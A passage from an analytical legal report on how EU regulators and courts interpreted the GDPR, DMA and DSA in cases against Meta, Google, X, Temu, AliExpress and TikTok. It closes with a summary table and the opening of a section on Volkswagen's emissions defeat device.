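Before 2018 Facebook had largely relied on its users' consent. The GDPR made valid consent harder to obtain, particularly where a company demands it in return for a service that does not need the data. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, Meta switched to Article 6(1)(b), which covers processing "necessary for the performance of a contract to which the data subject is party". (The data subject is the person the data describe.) Meta's new terms of service promised a personalised service, including advertisements. On Meta's reading, the processing was necessary because it could not deliver this service without the data.

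The weakness in this argument is that Meta wrote the terms. If a company can make processing necessary by promising it in a contract, it can give itself permission for almost anything. noyb, a Vienna privacy group founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, filed complaints the same day.

The complaints went to Meta's lead regulator, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which in 2021 circulated a draft decision that largely took Meta's side. According to LexBlog, the commission found that Meta had not been open enough with users, but that it did not have to rely on consent, because the GDPR did not "explicitly preclude" the contract ground. So a European regulator argued that what the text does not expressly forbid is allowed, which is the reasoning that the popular explanation attributes to American firms. Meta was not alone in its reading, although the same argument from a French or German regulator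 would have been stronger evidence against that explanation, because Ireland is a common-law country.

It was in a minority, though. In 2014 the EU's data protection authorities had jointly advised that the same ground in the previous law did not cover processing that a company imposes on its customers without really needing it. Their successor body, the European Data Protection Board, repeated the point in guidelines completed in October 2019, stating that a contract "cannot artificially expand" the processing a company needs to carry out.

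The Irish regulator may have tried to change those guidelines. noyb's *The Irish DPC's role in the EDPB Guidelines on Article 6(1)(b)* (2021) draws on drafting papers from a freedom-of-information request and says that the Irish side pushed for a broad reading of "necessary". noyb was a party to the dispute, and it had to assume which comments were Irish because the authorities' names were redacted. The assumption is plausible, because the later draft decision took the same position. If it is right, the Irish regulator lost the argument in 2019 and still applied its own view in 2021.

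The law was therefore unsettled in 2018, and less so after October 2019. From then on Meta was relying on a reading that most European regulators had publicly rejected, although the one regulator with direct authority over Meta shared it. A cautious company might have switched to consent at that point, but trusting its own regulator was a respectable reason not to.

Under the GDPR, a lead regulator must show such a draft to its counterparts in the other countries concerned. Authorities from ten countries objected in each of two cases, one on Facebook and one on Instagram, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta fined 390 million for unlawful processing of personal data*. The Irish regulator did not give way, so the dispute went to the Board. The Board is made up of the national authorities, and its rulings in such disputes bind them.

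In *Binding Decision 3/2022 on the dispute submitted by the Irish SA* (2022), which concerns the Facebook complaint, the EDPB decided that behavioural advertising, which relies on tracking what people do, was not necessary for Meta's contract with its users. Its reasons drew on both the wording and the purpose of the law. First, people join Facebook to communicate with others. Second, on the Irish regulator's reading, a company could legalise nearly any use of data by writing it into a contract, and the consent rules would then have little effect. This second reason applies the principle of effectiveness without naming it.

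The Irish regulator had to adopt the Board's view. In January 2023 it announced fines of €210 million over Facebook and €180 million over Instagram, €390 million in all. Its draft had proposed at most €36 million over Facebook, for the lack of openness alone. The Irish Times' *EU privacy regulators instruct Irish DPC to revise decision in Meta rulings* (2022) reports that Meta had set aside €2 billion for European fines it expected over the following year. That sum covered several cases, so it does not show that Meta expected to lose this one.

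### Legitimate interests, and the Court's first answer

The Irish decisions gave Meta three months to comply. In April 2023 it moved to Article 6(1)(f), which allows processing "necessary for the purposes of the legitimate interests pursued by the controller" (the company in charge of the data) unless the user's interests or rights override them. Meta had some textual support, because recital 47 of the GDPR says that direct marketing may count as a legitimate interest. The Board had ruled only on contract, so Meta could change its legal ground and carry on without openly defying anyone. Whitaker, of the law firm Mills & Reeve, writes that the move worried regulators across the EU and that Norway's regulator asked Ireland's for a temporary ban.

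The Court of Justice ruled on both grounds that July, in a case that had begun under competition law. In 2019 the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had forbidden Meta to combine Facebook data with data from its other services and from outside websites without users' consent. Meta sued, and the German court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required. *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, a commentary in the journal *European Papers*, explains that the ruling also allows a competition authority to treat a breach of the GDPR as a "vital clue" that a company has abused its dominance, provided it first seeks the cooperation of the data protection authorities.

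To assess the contract ground, the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the rule that judges read exceptions strictly, which had also defeated BUPA's VAT scheme. It held that the rule covers every ground that lets a company process data without consent. Processing is "necessary" for a contract only if it is "objectively indispensable for a purpose that is integral to the contractual obligation". It is not enough that the contract mentions the processing or that the processing is useful. Facebook could offer an equivalent service without personalised content, so personalisation did not appear indispensable, although the judges left the final check to the German court.

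This reading of "necessary" is closer to the word's ordinary meaning than Meta's. A thing is necessary if one can't do without it, but Meta needed the word to cover whatever it had chosen to promise. An American textualist might well have ruled against Meta here too, so excessive literalism doesn't explain what went wrong at this first stage.

The Court rejected legitimate interests as a ground for Meta's personalised advertising. It accepted that recital 47 mentions direct marketing, but the same recital says that users' interests may prevail where they do not reasonably expect the processing. The Court held that even though Facebook is free, its users cannot reasonably expect it to use their data for personalised advertising without their consent. The scale of the tracking also counted against Meta, because it covered much or nearly all of what users did online and could make them feel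 constantly watched. The text of Article 6(1)(f) calls for a balancing exercise that might have favoured either side, so Meta lost this point because of context and the weight the Court gave to fundamental rights.

Norway banned the practice on its own territory later that month. In August Meta announced that it would switch to consent, and in October the Board extended the ban to the whole European Economic Area. Meta made the switch in November, after about seven months on the second ground. By then it had continued to personalise advertisements for five and a half years after noyb's complaints. Each new ground raised a new legal question that regulators had to work through before they could act, but each also gave users a little more control than the last.

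### Did the Court endorse paying to refuse?

From November 2023 Meta asked its European users either to accept personalised advertising or to pay for a version without advertisements, which cost €9.99 a month on the web and €12.99 on a phone. The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, and Meta argued that people who had a paid alternative were free to refuse.

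Meta based this on a clause in the July judgment. The Court of Justice had written that users must be free to refuse particular processing operations without giving up the service altogether, and must therefore have, "if necessary for an appropriate fee, an equivalent alternative" without that processing.

Lamb (2025), a vice president in Meta's legal department, sets out the company's case in *Why the Commission's Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA*. He says the EU's highest court declared that a dominant company can validly obtain consent by offering a choice between a subscription and a free, personalised service. He adds that authorities and courts in France, Denmark and Germany have consistently supported this model, and that many European companies use it.

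The argument is serious because the Court mentioned a fee in a case about Meta, though it did not have to. Kuenzler reads the judgment the same way in the journal article *Meta's peculiar acumen*, concluding that it lets dominant social media companies charge an appropriate fee to users who refuse to have their data processed.

But Lamb goes too far when he says that the Court "specifically assessed our ads business model". In July 2023 Meta had no subscription to assess. The remark about a fee is also missing from the Court's formal ruling, which the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA) reproduces in *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023). The Court held only that a dominant position does not in itself rule out valid consent, that it is an important factor, and that the company has to prove the consent was free. The judges left it to the German court to apply this to Meta's users.

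The clause also requires a fee to be "necessary" and "appropriate", but the Court did not explain how to test either. Users must be able to refuse operations individually, and the judgment's next paragraph adds that they should be able to consent separately to the use of data from outside Facebook. Under Meta's offer, a user could not accept tracking within Facebook, refuse it elsewhere, and keep the free service. The judgment therefore allows some paid alternatives, but probably not Meta's original version.

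The national decisions help Meta less than Lamb suggests, because they mostly concerned newspaper sites and other websites that are easier to replace than a social network where all of a person's friends are.

In April 2024, at the request of the Dutch, Norwegian and Hamburg authorities, the Board issued an opinion that in most cases large online platforms would not obtain valid consent if they offered only a choice between behavioural advertising and a fee. It did not rule out fees altogether, but advised platforms to consider a third, free option with advertising that uses little or no personal data. Its reasons were mainly contextual and purposive. It cited the imbalance of power between a large platform and its users, the harm to users of losing touch with their contacts, and the danger that data protection would become something people have to buy. Meta challenged the opinion in court,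 but the General Court dismissed the case as inadmissible because the opinion did not bind the company. The words "in most cases" left Meta a little room to argue that its own case was different.

### The Digital Markets Act decision

By then the DMA also applied, adding to the GDPR's requirements. Article 5(2) forbids a gatekeeper from combining personal data from one of its main services with data from its other services or from third parties, unless the user "has been presented with the specific choice and has given consent" as the GDPR defines it. Wolters Kluwer's *The DMA's Teeth* stresses that, because valid GDPR consent lifts the ban, the dispute over paying to refuse consent also arises under the DMA. Recital 36 explains that the "specific choice" means gatekeepers should offer a less personalised but equivalent alternative and should not make the service conditional on consent.

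The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta on 25 March 2024, less than three weeks after these duties took effect, and issued preliminary findings in July (*Case DMA.100055*, 2024). SCL's *European Commission says Meta's "pay or consent" model breaches Digital Markets Act* (2024), from a British society for technology lawyers, summarises the two objections: the binary choice forced users to consent to the combination of their data, and it did not offer them a less personalised but equivalent version of the social networks.

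On 23 April 2025 the Commission confirmed both objections and fined Meta €200 million, according to SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025). The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA* reports that the breach lasted only from March to November 2024, when Meta added a free option with less personalised advertising. The Commission later told national regulators that the binary choice had inhibited the specific consent the article requires, according to meeting minutes it published.

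The wording of Article 5(2) firmly supports the Commission's objection about choice. A user who must either accept everything or pay to avoid all advertising has not had a specific choice about combining data. The wording does not settle whether the less personalised version must be free. Article 5(4), the rule that caught Apple, says "free of charge", while Article 5(2) and its recital do not. A lawyer could argue, as the Commission did against Apple on security, that the legislators included such words where they wanted them. The answer therefore depends on the word "equivalent" and on the aim of the rule, which is to stop gatekeepers from using their size to gather data that smaller competitors cannot match. A monthly price would push most people back towards consent, and the gatekeeper would keep getting their data. Gorecka, in a comment on the case, accordingly sees it as part of an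 enforcement style that focuses on outcomes.

Meta also argues from the DMA's purpose. Lamb argues that the decision defeats the DMA's goals by making it harder for new European companies to find customers. He reports that less personalised ads use almost 90 per cent less data, that they lead to 70 per cent fewer purchases and similar actions on Meta's own services, and that users close ads as "irrelevant" or "repetitive" almost 800 per cent more often. These are Meta's early figures, and he does not say how often users closed ads before. They do show how much the data are worth to Meta, an advantage that Article 5(2) was meant to limit. Meta evidently knows that Brussels cares about the spirit of the law. Seven weeks before the fine, Meta (2025) said in its compliance report that its measures matched and often exceeded "both the letter and spirit of the DMA".

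Lamb's complaint about guidance is stronger. He says that the Commission kept changing its requirements in 2024 and repeatedly told Meta it would never be able to approve a proposal in advance. *The Anatomy of the DMA Process*, by Feasey, Monti and de Streel, reports similar complaints from interviews with 21 organisations, including three gatekeepers. It suggests that the Commission may fear that companies will use its guidance against it in court, and that its reluctance to give guidance may encourage gatekeepers to comply in small steps, citing Meta's model as an example. It also notes that no gatekeeper had formally asked the Commission to specify a duty, though Meta did not have that option under Article 5. The lack of clear guidance from the Commission explains some of the changes since 2024, but not the years when Meta relied on the contract ground, because the Board's guidance was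 public and fairly clear at the time.

### The 2026 terms and the appeal

The dispute continued after Meta introduced the free option in November 2024. The fine did not cover that option, but *How Will the EU DMA 'Pay or Consent' Decision Impact Meta's Business?*, from ICLE, an American research centre critical of the DMA, quotes the Commission as saying it was "possible that Meta's non-compliance is ongoing". Meta therefore still risked daily penalties.

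In December 2025 Meta agreed to change users' advertising choices again. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) says that from January 2026 users would choose between sharing all their data for fully personalised advertising and sharing less for more limited personalised advertising. The Commission said Meta's social networks had never offered such a choice before, which implies that it did not think the 2024 option had provided one. It wrote that it "acknowledges" the undertaking, which is more guarded than saying it "approves".

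BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, argues in *Analysis of Meta 2026 changes to its consent for ads mechanism* (2026) that the new terms still break the DMA, the GDPR and consumer law. It objects to the amount of data Meta collects and to wording and screen design that steer people towards consent, and it wants the Commission to impose periodic penalties. In Check My Ads' *Open Letter DMA vs Meta* (2026), campaigners ask Meta to put all three options, including the subscription, on the first screen. The dispute has moved from whether users have a free alternative to how Meta presents it, so Article 13's ban on non-neutral choices is likely to matter more than Article 5(2).

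Meta has not conceded any point of law. In its March 2026 compliance report, Meta (2026) says that it has complied fully since March 2024, disputes the Commission's "interpretative framework", and says it added the free option "to avoid significant fines". Its appeal against the April 2025 decision was then still before the General Court. Meta probably has to overturn both of the Commission's findings. The 2023 judgment gives it a real argument that consent can be freely given when refusing costs money. The judgment helps much less with the "specific choice" requirement, because those words are in the DMA and the Court was interpreting the GDPR.

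## What decided the cases against Google, X, TikTok and other platforms?

The Apple and Meta cases only partly test the popular explanation, because the wording and the purpose of the law often both favoured the Commission. Its later decisions against Google, X, Temu and AliExpress add more evidence. For each finding, it helps to ask what the Commission had to rely on:

- Plain wording, which an American court would probably have applied in the same way.
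- An open term, such as "similar" services, whose meaning the Commission settled by looking at the law's aims and context.
- A clause that expressly requires effective compliance or forbids circumvention, which makes purpose part of the text.

If foreign firms get into trouble by reading EU law too literally, they should lose mainly over terms that are open to interpretation. Overly literal reading doesn't explain a loss under plain wording or under an effectiveness clause, since a firm that breaches such a clause has overlooked part of the text.

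### Google Search and "distinct" services

Article 6(5) of the DMA forbids gatekeepers from treating their own services "more favourably, in ranking and related indexing and crawling" than other companies' similar services. Google had years of warning of this rule. Tech Policy Press traces it to a competition case that the Commission brought in 2010. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in that case in 2017 for giving its own comparison-shopping service a better place in search results than competing services. The Court of Justice rejected Google's final appeal in 2024, after legislators had written a ban on self-preferencing into the DMA.

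On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Alphabet, Google's parent company, €460 million under Article 6(5). The Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026) finds that Google favoured its own services for shopping, flights, trains, hotels, local places, translation, sports results and games.

The two sides disagreed about whether the box Google shows for hotel searches is part of its search engine or a separate service. According to PPC Land, a trade publication on search advertising that examined the 153-page decision, Google's results page can include a box with an interactive map, a calendar, filters such as "city centre" and up to four places to stay. Competing hotel-comparison sites could not link to an interactive map of their own in a comparable way. If the box is part of the search engine, Google is answering the user's question and favouring nothing, but if it is a separate service,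 Google is giving its own service the best place on the page.

Alphabet argued, largely from the DMA's text, that the box was part of the search engine. The DMA defines search results as information in any format, including direct answers. It also uses an older definition of a search engine, as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites". Alphabet said that this phrase sets a minimum requirement for a search engine and does not limit what one may show. It pointed out that no search engine returns results from every website for every query, and that crawling the web is only one way to collect information. Alphabet also cited the DMA's annex to argue that a separate service exists only where people use it for a different purpose, and that the Commission would have to prove this with evidence about users.

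The Commission accepted that results can take any format, but it judged the purpose of each box by its functions. For commercial searches, a box is a distinct service when it lets people filter and compare competing offers on the results page with a view to a transaction. For other searches, a box is a distinct service when people can use it for something unrelated to searching the internet, such as translating a phrase or playing solitaire. The Commission added a separate test based on the source of the content. It held that the content of Google's sports box does not come from a search of websites at large, because Google fills the box mainly with data licensed from selected companies.

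The word "distinct" comes from recital 51, not Article 6(5). The recital mentions groups of results embedded in a search page that "certain end users" consider or use as a distinct or additional service. Anyone who read it could see that the legislators had boxes like Google's in mind. But it also refers to what users think and do, which partly supports Alphabet's demand for evidence about them. The test based on sources looks even weaker, because the DMA's definition of search results does not depend on where the information came from. PPC Land reports that a Frankfurt court, in a dispute about Google's AI-written summaries, read the idea of a separate product under Article 6(5) narrowly. Alphabet's interpretation was therefore at least defensible.

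The parties also disagreed about what "similar" means. Alphabet said that two services are similar only if users treat one as an alternative to the other, which is roughly how competition lawyers define a market. The Commission replied that the DMA complements competition law and that its recitals deliberately avoid market definition, so services are similar if they perform similar tasks and have similar functions. The Commission's reasoning relies on context and purpose, but the result also fits ordinary English, in which two things can be similar without being interchangeable.

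Alphabet had less room to argue about "ranking". The Commission took the term to include how often a service appears, how much information Google shows about it, whether it has pictures and what users can do with it. Recital 52 leaves little doubt about this reading because it extends ranking to all forms of relative prominence, although the DMA's definition refers to the "relevance" of search results but the "prominence" of offers on other platforms. The Commission also held that Google does not treat competitors equally if they must become its business partners to get the same prominence, because they then become suppliers to Google's own service.

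### Purpose without proof of harm

Alphabet complained that the Commission had no evidence that its conduct harmed competing services, suppliers or users. The Commission answered that it did not need any. Under Recital 11, the DMA applies regardless of a practice's actual or likely effects on competition in a particular market. The DMA also lists gravity, duration and recurrence as factors in setting a fine, but not effects. Here the Commission read the list literally, inferring that any factor missing from it was irrelevant.

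This seems right on the text, but it is slightly at odds with a method that gives so much weight to purpose. The DMA exists to keep markets contestable and fair, so one might expect the Commission to ask whether Google's page design had made them less so. The legislators decided against that inquiry, partly because the older competition cases had taken so long.

The search decision therefore rests mainly on open terms, and it fits the popular explanation better than any other 2026 finding. But the record does not suggest that Google was surprised. It met the Commission ten times about the issue between April 2024 and July 2025, and in June 2024 it suggested that it could remove designs that seemed to benefit a separate Google service. In its preliminary findings of March 2025, the Commission described two ways to comply. Google could give competing services the same prominence or strip the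 boxes of functions that go beyond search. Alphabet said in its 2025 and 2026 compliance reports that the measures it introduced in March 2024 were sufficient and that it had made no further changes.

The Commission concluded that Alphabet "could not have been unaware" of the breach. It counted about 28 months of non-compliance, from 7 March 2024 until the decision, and classed that duration as medium. The fine was about 0.13 per cent of Alphabet's 2025 worldwide turnover of roughly €357 billion. The legal maximum was around €35.6 billion.

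Alphabet argued that the Commission usually does not fine companies in novel cases. It cited several competition decisions, including one about the phone maker Motorola, in which the Commission had found an abuse but imposed no fine. The Commission replied that novelty was only one of several factors in those cases, and that in Motorola's case national courts had also disagreed about the law. But it did take into account that this was one of the first decisions under the DMA.

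The Commission sounded friendlier in public than in its decision. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) says that Google had proposed and begun testing changes to its shopping, hotel and flight results, which the Commission called "substantial progress towards compliance". PPC Land notes that the decision records no changes since March 2024, but thinks both accounts can be true, because a decision covers the measures in force and tests belong to the next stage. The timing suggests that Google could have offered more much earlier.

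### Google Play and a fee that lasted too long

On the same day, the Commission fined Google €430 million under Article 5(4), the rule Apple had broken, for restricting steering in its app store, Google Play. According to the Commission, Google prevented developers from freely promoting offers and concluding contracts through the channels of their choice, including competing app stores.

The plain wording of Article 5(4) supports this part of the decision. The article expressly covers contracts made outside the gatekeeper's platform, and a ban on directing customers to another app store contradicts that quite directly.

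As in Apple's case, the Commission allowed a fee for introducing a new customer, despite the words "free of charge". But it found that Google's steering fees were too high and that Google charged them for too long. Google's 2024 terms set the acquisition fee at 10 per cent of most purchases for two years, on top of a charge for ongoing services. In August 2025 Google said it would cut the acquisition fee to 3 per cent. The Commission did not say what rate or period would have been acceptable when it announced the fine.

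Google lost on fees under an open-ended standard that does not appear in the article. The case is not good evidence for the popular explanation, because a literal reader would have taken "free of charge" at face value, charged developers nothing and been safe. Google could charge a fee only because the Commission read the article together with a recital, and it then overestimated how much it could charge. After April 2025, Google also had the Apple decision to learn from, and the Commission says that the changes Google has since made to its terms are "good progress towards compliance".

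### Google's reply

Within hours, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote that this way of applying the DMA "continues to break everyday products", according to PPC Land. The publication summarises his main argument as being that compliance means removing useful features. The decision allows Google to keep its boxes if it gives similar services the same prominence. But a page with five equally prominent hotel maps would not be very useful, so in practice Google may well have to remove some of the boxes.

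Google said the Commission's Play Store demands amount to a loophole around its app checks and expose users to more risk (Android Authority, 2026). Apple's similar argument about links to outside websites failed partly because Article 5(4) has no security exception.

In July Google said it was considering an appeal against the fines. In September it went to court over different decisions. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) covers its appeal against an order to share search data with competing search engines. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* adds that the appeal also covers an order to open Android to competing AI services, and that Google's stated concern is privacy. Both orders are specification decisions from July 2026. The European Commission says these decisions cannot lead to fines, so they do not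 count as losses for Google's reading of its duties.

### X: badges, advertisements and researchers

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for three breaches of the DSA. This was the Commission's first fine under the DSA. None of the three findings concerned what users may say, although JD Vance, the American vice-president, had described the expected fine as punishment for refusing to censor people.

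The best-known finding against X concerns the blue tick. Before Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, the tick meant that the company had confirmed who was behind a prominent account. X then sold it to subscribers, but kept the symbol and the word "verified". Article 25(1) of the DSA forbids platforms to design interfaces that "deceive or manipulate" users. The Commission found that anyone could buy the tick without X meaningfully checking their identity, which made it harder to judge whether an account was authentic. It added that although the DSA does not require platforms to verify users, it forbids them to claim falsely that they have.

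"Deceives" is a broad word but hardly a technical one, and its ordinary meaning covers a "verified" label on an account nobody has verified. X's most promising textual argument is probably Article 25(2), which exempts practices already covered by the GDPR or by EU law on unfair commercial practices. Misleading people about a badge could be an unfair commercial practice, but so could most of the deceptive designs a platform might use on consumers, and exempting them all would leave Article 25 with very little effect. A court that applied the principle of effectiveness would therefore be inclined to read the exemption narrowly. If the appeal is decided on that point, purpose will matter more to this finding than the word "deceives" suggests.

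The Commission also found fault with X's archive of advertisements. Article 39 requires the largest platforms to publish a searchable and reliable archive and lists what it must contain, including the advertisement itself and who paid for it. The Commission found that X's archive lacked the content and topic of advertisements and the legal entity that had paid for them, and that searches took so long that they undermined the archive's purpose. A company that read only the wording would have found most of these requirements in the list.

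The remaining breach concerned researchers' access to data. Article 40(12) requires the largest platforms to give qualified researchers access, "without undue delay", to the service's publicly visible data if they use it to study risks to the public in the EU. X's terms of service prohibited these researchers from collecting the data independently, for instance by scraping (copying it from web pages with software), and the Commission found that X's application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way.

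The article does not mention scraping, so a platform could argue that it may choose the method of access as long as researchers get the data. Recital 98 counts against this argument because it says that platforms should not prevent qualifying researchers from using publicly accessible data. The Commission therefore relied partly on a term that is open to interpretation, "give access", but a platform that bans scraping and also obstructs its own alternative would find it hard to defend itself under almost any reading of that term.

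X challenged the decision in the General Court in February 2026 and may still win on the law or on the size of the fine. But its conduct does not look much like creative compliance, because it left out of its archive some of the information that the law lists. Apple, by contrast, wrote terms that it could defend sentence by sentence. The Commission kept other parts of its investigation of X open, including those on illegal content, and in January 2026 opened a new case over X's chatbot, Grok.

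### Temu and AliExpress: a duty to be effective

The DSA refers to results, so the cases brought under it against two Chinese-owned marketplaces have little to do with hidden purposes. The largest platforms must assess the serious risks their services create, including the spread of illegal products, and must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce them. A policy on paper is therefore not enough, much as under Article 8(1) of the DMA.

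In July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million, which Stan (2026), in *AliExpress fine*, calls its biggest DSA penalty so far. The Munich Eye's *EU Imposes Record Fine on AliExpress for Digital Services Act Violations* says the company failed to take adequate measures against the sale of banned, unsafe or counterfeit products. In June 2025 the Commission had preliminarily found that AliExpress did not properly apply its own penalties to sellers who repeatedly posted illegal goods, and that dishonest sellers could manipulate its moderation system. If those findings are right, AliExpress had rules that looked adequate but enforced them poorly.

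Temu's case began with a similar accusation. In *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*, the European Commission objected to the company's measures against illegal products. Its investigators bought goods on the site as ordinary customers would and concluded that shoppers were very likely to come across unsafe items, such as baby toys and small electronics. The Commission also criticised Temu's risk assessment for relying on general information about the industry rather than on details of its own marketplace.

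The Commission later confirmed a breach and fined Temu €200 million. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) describes the action plan the Commission accepted in October 2026. Temu will carry out a risk analysis specific to its platform and use "reliable metrics" to check whether its measures work. It will also examine whether its recommendations spread illegal goods and how sellers use its features to promote them. It has four months to produce an interim assessment.

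These two findings belong with the effectiveness clauses. The duty is still imprecise, because no marketplace with millions of listings can keep out every dangerous toy and the law does not say how many are too many. The words "reasonable" and "proportionate" give a company some protection, but a court has yet to settle how much. A marketplace can therefore make an honest mistake about how much the duty requires, but it can't claim that it read the duty literally and concluded that results did not matter, because the text also says "effective".

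### Commitments and open accusations

The Commission can also close a DSA case by accepting a company's commitments and making them legally binding. It then makes no finding that the company broke the law, although it can fine the company for breaching those commitments. These cases show what the Commission wanted and what the company was willing to offer, but not whose reading of the law was correct.

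TikTok's case is the most useful comparison with X's. In May 2025 the Commission found preliminarily that TikTok's advertising archive gave too little information about what advertisements contained, whom they targeted and who had paid for them. The objection resembled the one against X, which was also made under Article 39. TikTok offered to show each advertisement in full, update the archive within 24 hours and add more ways to search it. The Commission accepted the offer on 5 December 2025, the day it fined X. This offer is enough to explain why TikTok paid no fine, without assuming that it was better than X at reading EU law.

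TikTok had settled earlier over TikTok Lite, an app launched in France and Spain in April 2024 that rewarded users with points for activities such as watching videos. The Commission worried that the scheme was addictive, particularly for children, and said that TikTok had not assessed its risks before the launch. The DSA explicitly requires a very large platform to carry out an assessment before it introduces a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and in August 2024 made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU permanently. The settlement left undecided whether the likely impact was "critical", the one term open to interpretation that might have helped TikTok.

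Other companies have also settled parts of their cases. In June 2025 AliExpress made binding commitments on matters such as tracing its sellers and handling complaints, while the dispute about illegal products continued. The European Commission also accepted commitments from Meta on the tools that let Facebook and Instagram users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions (*Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). The Commission had earlier objected that Meta added unnecessary steps to the reporting process and used confusing design. The law requires these tools to be easy to access and user-friendly, so this objection also had a clear basis in the text.

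Accusations that the Commission has not confirmed should count for much less. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, the European Commission accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from fraudulent advertisements. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and personalised recommendations were addictive, and that the company had not adequately assessed the harm to users. It suggested that TikTok change the basic design of its service. In July it objected to much the same features of Facebook and Instagram, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026).

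Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, an article for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes this shift towards testing companies' risk assessments, especially on children's safety and addictive design. The shift makes the legal questions harder. The Commission can easily check whether an archive names the advertiser, but the DSA does not mention endless scrolling as such. To fine a company for it, the Commission has to show that this common design creates a serious risk and that the company did too little about it. Such cases would test purposive interpretation better than the ones the Commission has finished.

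### How much a Commission decision proves

Commission decisions that no court has reviewed are fairly reliable about facts such as dates, contract terms, page designs and meetings, because the company can contest any mistake. They are also the best guide to what the Commission will punish until a court rules. As evidence of what the law means, however, they deserve roughly the weight of a well-argued brief by one side. The Commission lost in *Illumina* and in the dispute over DSA fees, though it had been confident of its reading in both.

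Google's older competition cases give some idea of how its fines fare in court, though there are too few to calculate a meaningful percentage. The courts upheld the 2017 shopping fine in full and most of the 2018 Android decision. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the Android case concerned terms such as requiring phone manufacturers to pre-install Google's search and browser apps if they wanted its app store. Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026) gives the reduced Android fine as €4.125 billion, down from €4.343 billion. But in 2024 the General Court annulled a €1.49 billion fine over AdSense, Google's service for placing advertisements on other websites. In July 2026 the Commission was still trying to have that fine reinstated, according to The News International's *Will Google escape $1.7 billion EU fine?* (2026).

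The AdSense decision failed because the Commission had not considered all the relevant circumstances when it assessed how long Google's contracts tied up publishers. Intel, the American chipmaker, had a fine of more than €1 billion annulled because of faults in the Commission's economic analysis. The DMA removes much of that risk because the Commission no longer has to prove effects on competition. The DMA appeals will therefore depend more on interpretation, and the General Court has few DMA judgments to follow. Apple and Meta also challenge the size of their fines as disproportionate, according to Agence Europe's *Meta and Apple say fines imposed by European Commission under 'DMA'*.

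The concluded cases are also a skewed sample. Companies that changed course early often avoided a decision, so the fines fell mostly on companies that held out, and they over-represent disputes in which a company thought its position worth defending. According to ComplexDiscovery, the search decision is apparently the first published one to apply Article 6(5), so no earlier DMA decision supports its reading of "distinct".

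The table classifies the Commission's reasons before judicial review. A judgment could change both the result of a case and what decided it. Cases in which the Commission accepted changes or commitments without finding a breach cannot be classified.

| Firm and subject | Provision | Result | What decided it | Position in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, steering | DMA, Article 5(4) | €500 million fine, April 2025 | Wording and purpose, with the effectiveness clause | Appeal lodged in 2025 |
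| Apple, browser choice | DMA, Article 6(3) | Closed after changes, April 2025 | No finding | – |
| Meta, combining data | DMA, Article 5(2) | €200 million fine, April 2025 | Plain wording on choice; open term on an "equivalent" service | Appeal lodged in 2025 |
| Google, search | DMA, Article 6(5) | €460 million fine, July 2026 | Open terms read by purpose and context | Google considering an appeal in July 2026 |
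| Google, steering in Google Play | DMA, Article 5(4) | €430 million fine, July 2026 | Plain wording on restrictions; open standard on fees | Google considering an appeal in July 2026 |
| X, verification badge | DSA, Article 25(1) | Part of €120 million fine, December 2025 | Plain wording, unless the exemption applies | Appeal lodged in February 2026 |
| X, advertising archive | DSA, Article 39 | Part of the same fine | Plain wording | Same appeal |
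| X, researchers' access | DSA, Article 40(12) | Part of the same fine | Open term read with a recital | Same appeal |
| AliExpress, illegal products | DSA, duty to reduce risks | €550 million fine, July 2026 | Effectiveness clause | No judgment |
| Temu, illegal products | DSA, duties to assess and reduce risks | €200 million fine; action plan accepted October 2026 | Risk-assessment duty and effectiveness clause | No judgment |
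| TikTok, rewards in TikTok Lite | DSA, duties to assess and reduce risks | Binding commitments, August 2024 | No finding | – |
| AliExpress, seller tracing and complaints | DSA, several duties | Binding commitments, June 2025 | No finding | – |
| TikTok, advertising archive | DSA, Article 39 | Binding commitments, December 2025 | No finding | – |
| Meta, reporting and complaints | DSA, Articles 16 and 20 | Binding commitments | No finding | – |

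## Do firms from other legal traditions, including European ones, judge compliance better?

If foreign firms break EU law because purposive reading is new to them, firms used to it should make fewer such mistakes. European companies are the obvious group to check. Chinese companies are a useful second group, because Chinese law is codified, like that of most EU countries, and lets interpreters consider a statute's purpose. Comparing American companies with one another also helps, since a shared legal culture can't explain why some get into more trouble than others.

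### Volkswagen's emissions software

A 2007 EU regulation bans "defeat devices", parts of a car's design that make its emission controls less effective in normal driving. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the German carmaker Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust during the test. Volkswagen admitted fitting it to millions of cars, many in Europe. In Europe, it argued that the software helped to protect the engine over time, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Volkswagen loses top EU court case in diesel scandal*.

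In *CLCV*, a case named after a consumer association, a French investigating judge asked the Court of Justice what the ban covered. The software controlled a valve that feeds exhaust gas back into the engine, which reduces nitrogen oxide emissions. According to Debrecen Sun, a Hungarian news site, an expert told the French investigation that the cars would have emitted much less nitrogen oxide if the valve had worked on the road as it did in the tests, but their engines would have clogged up sooner and cost more to maintain.

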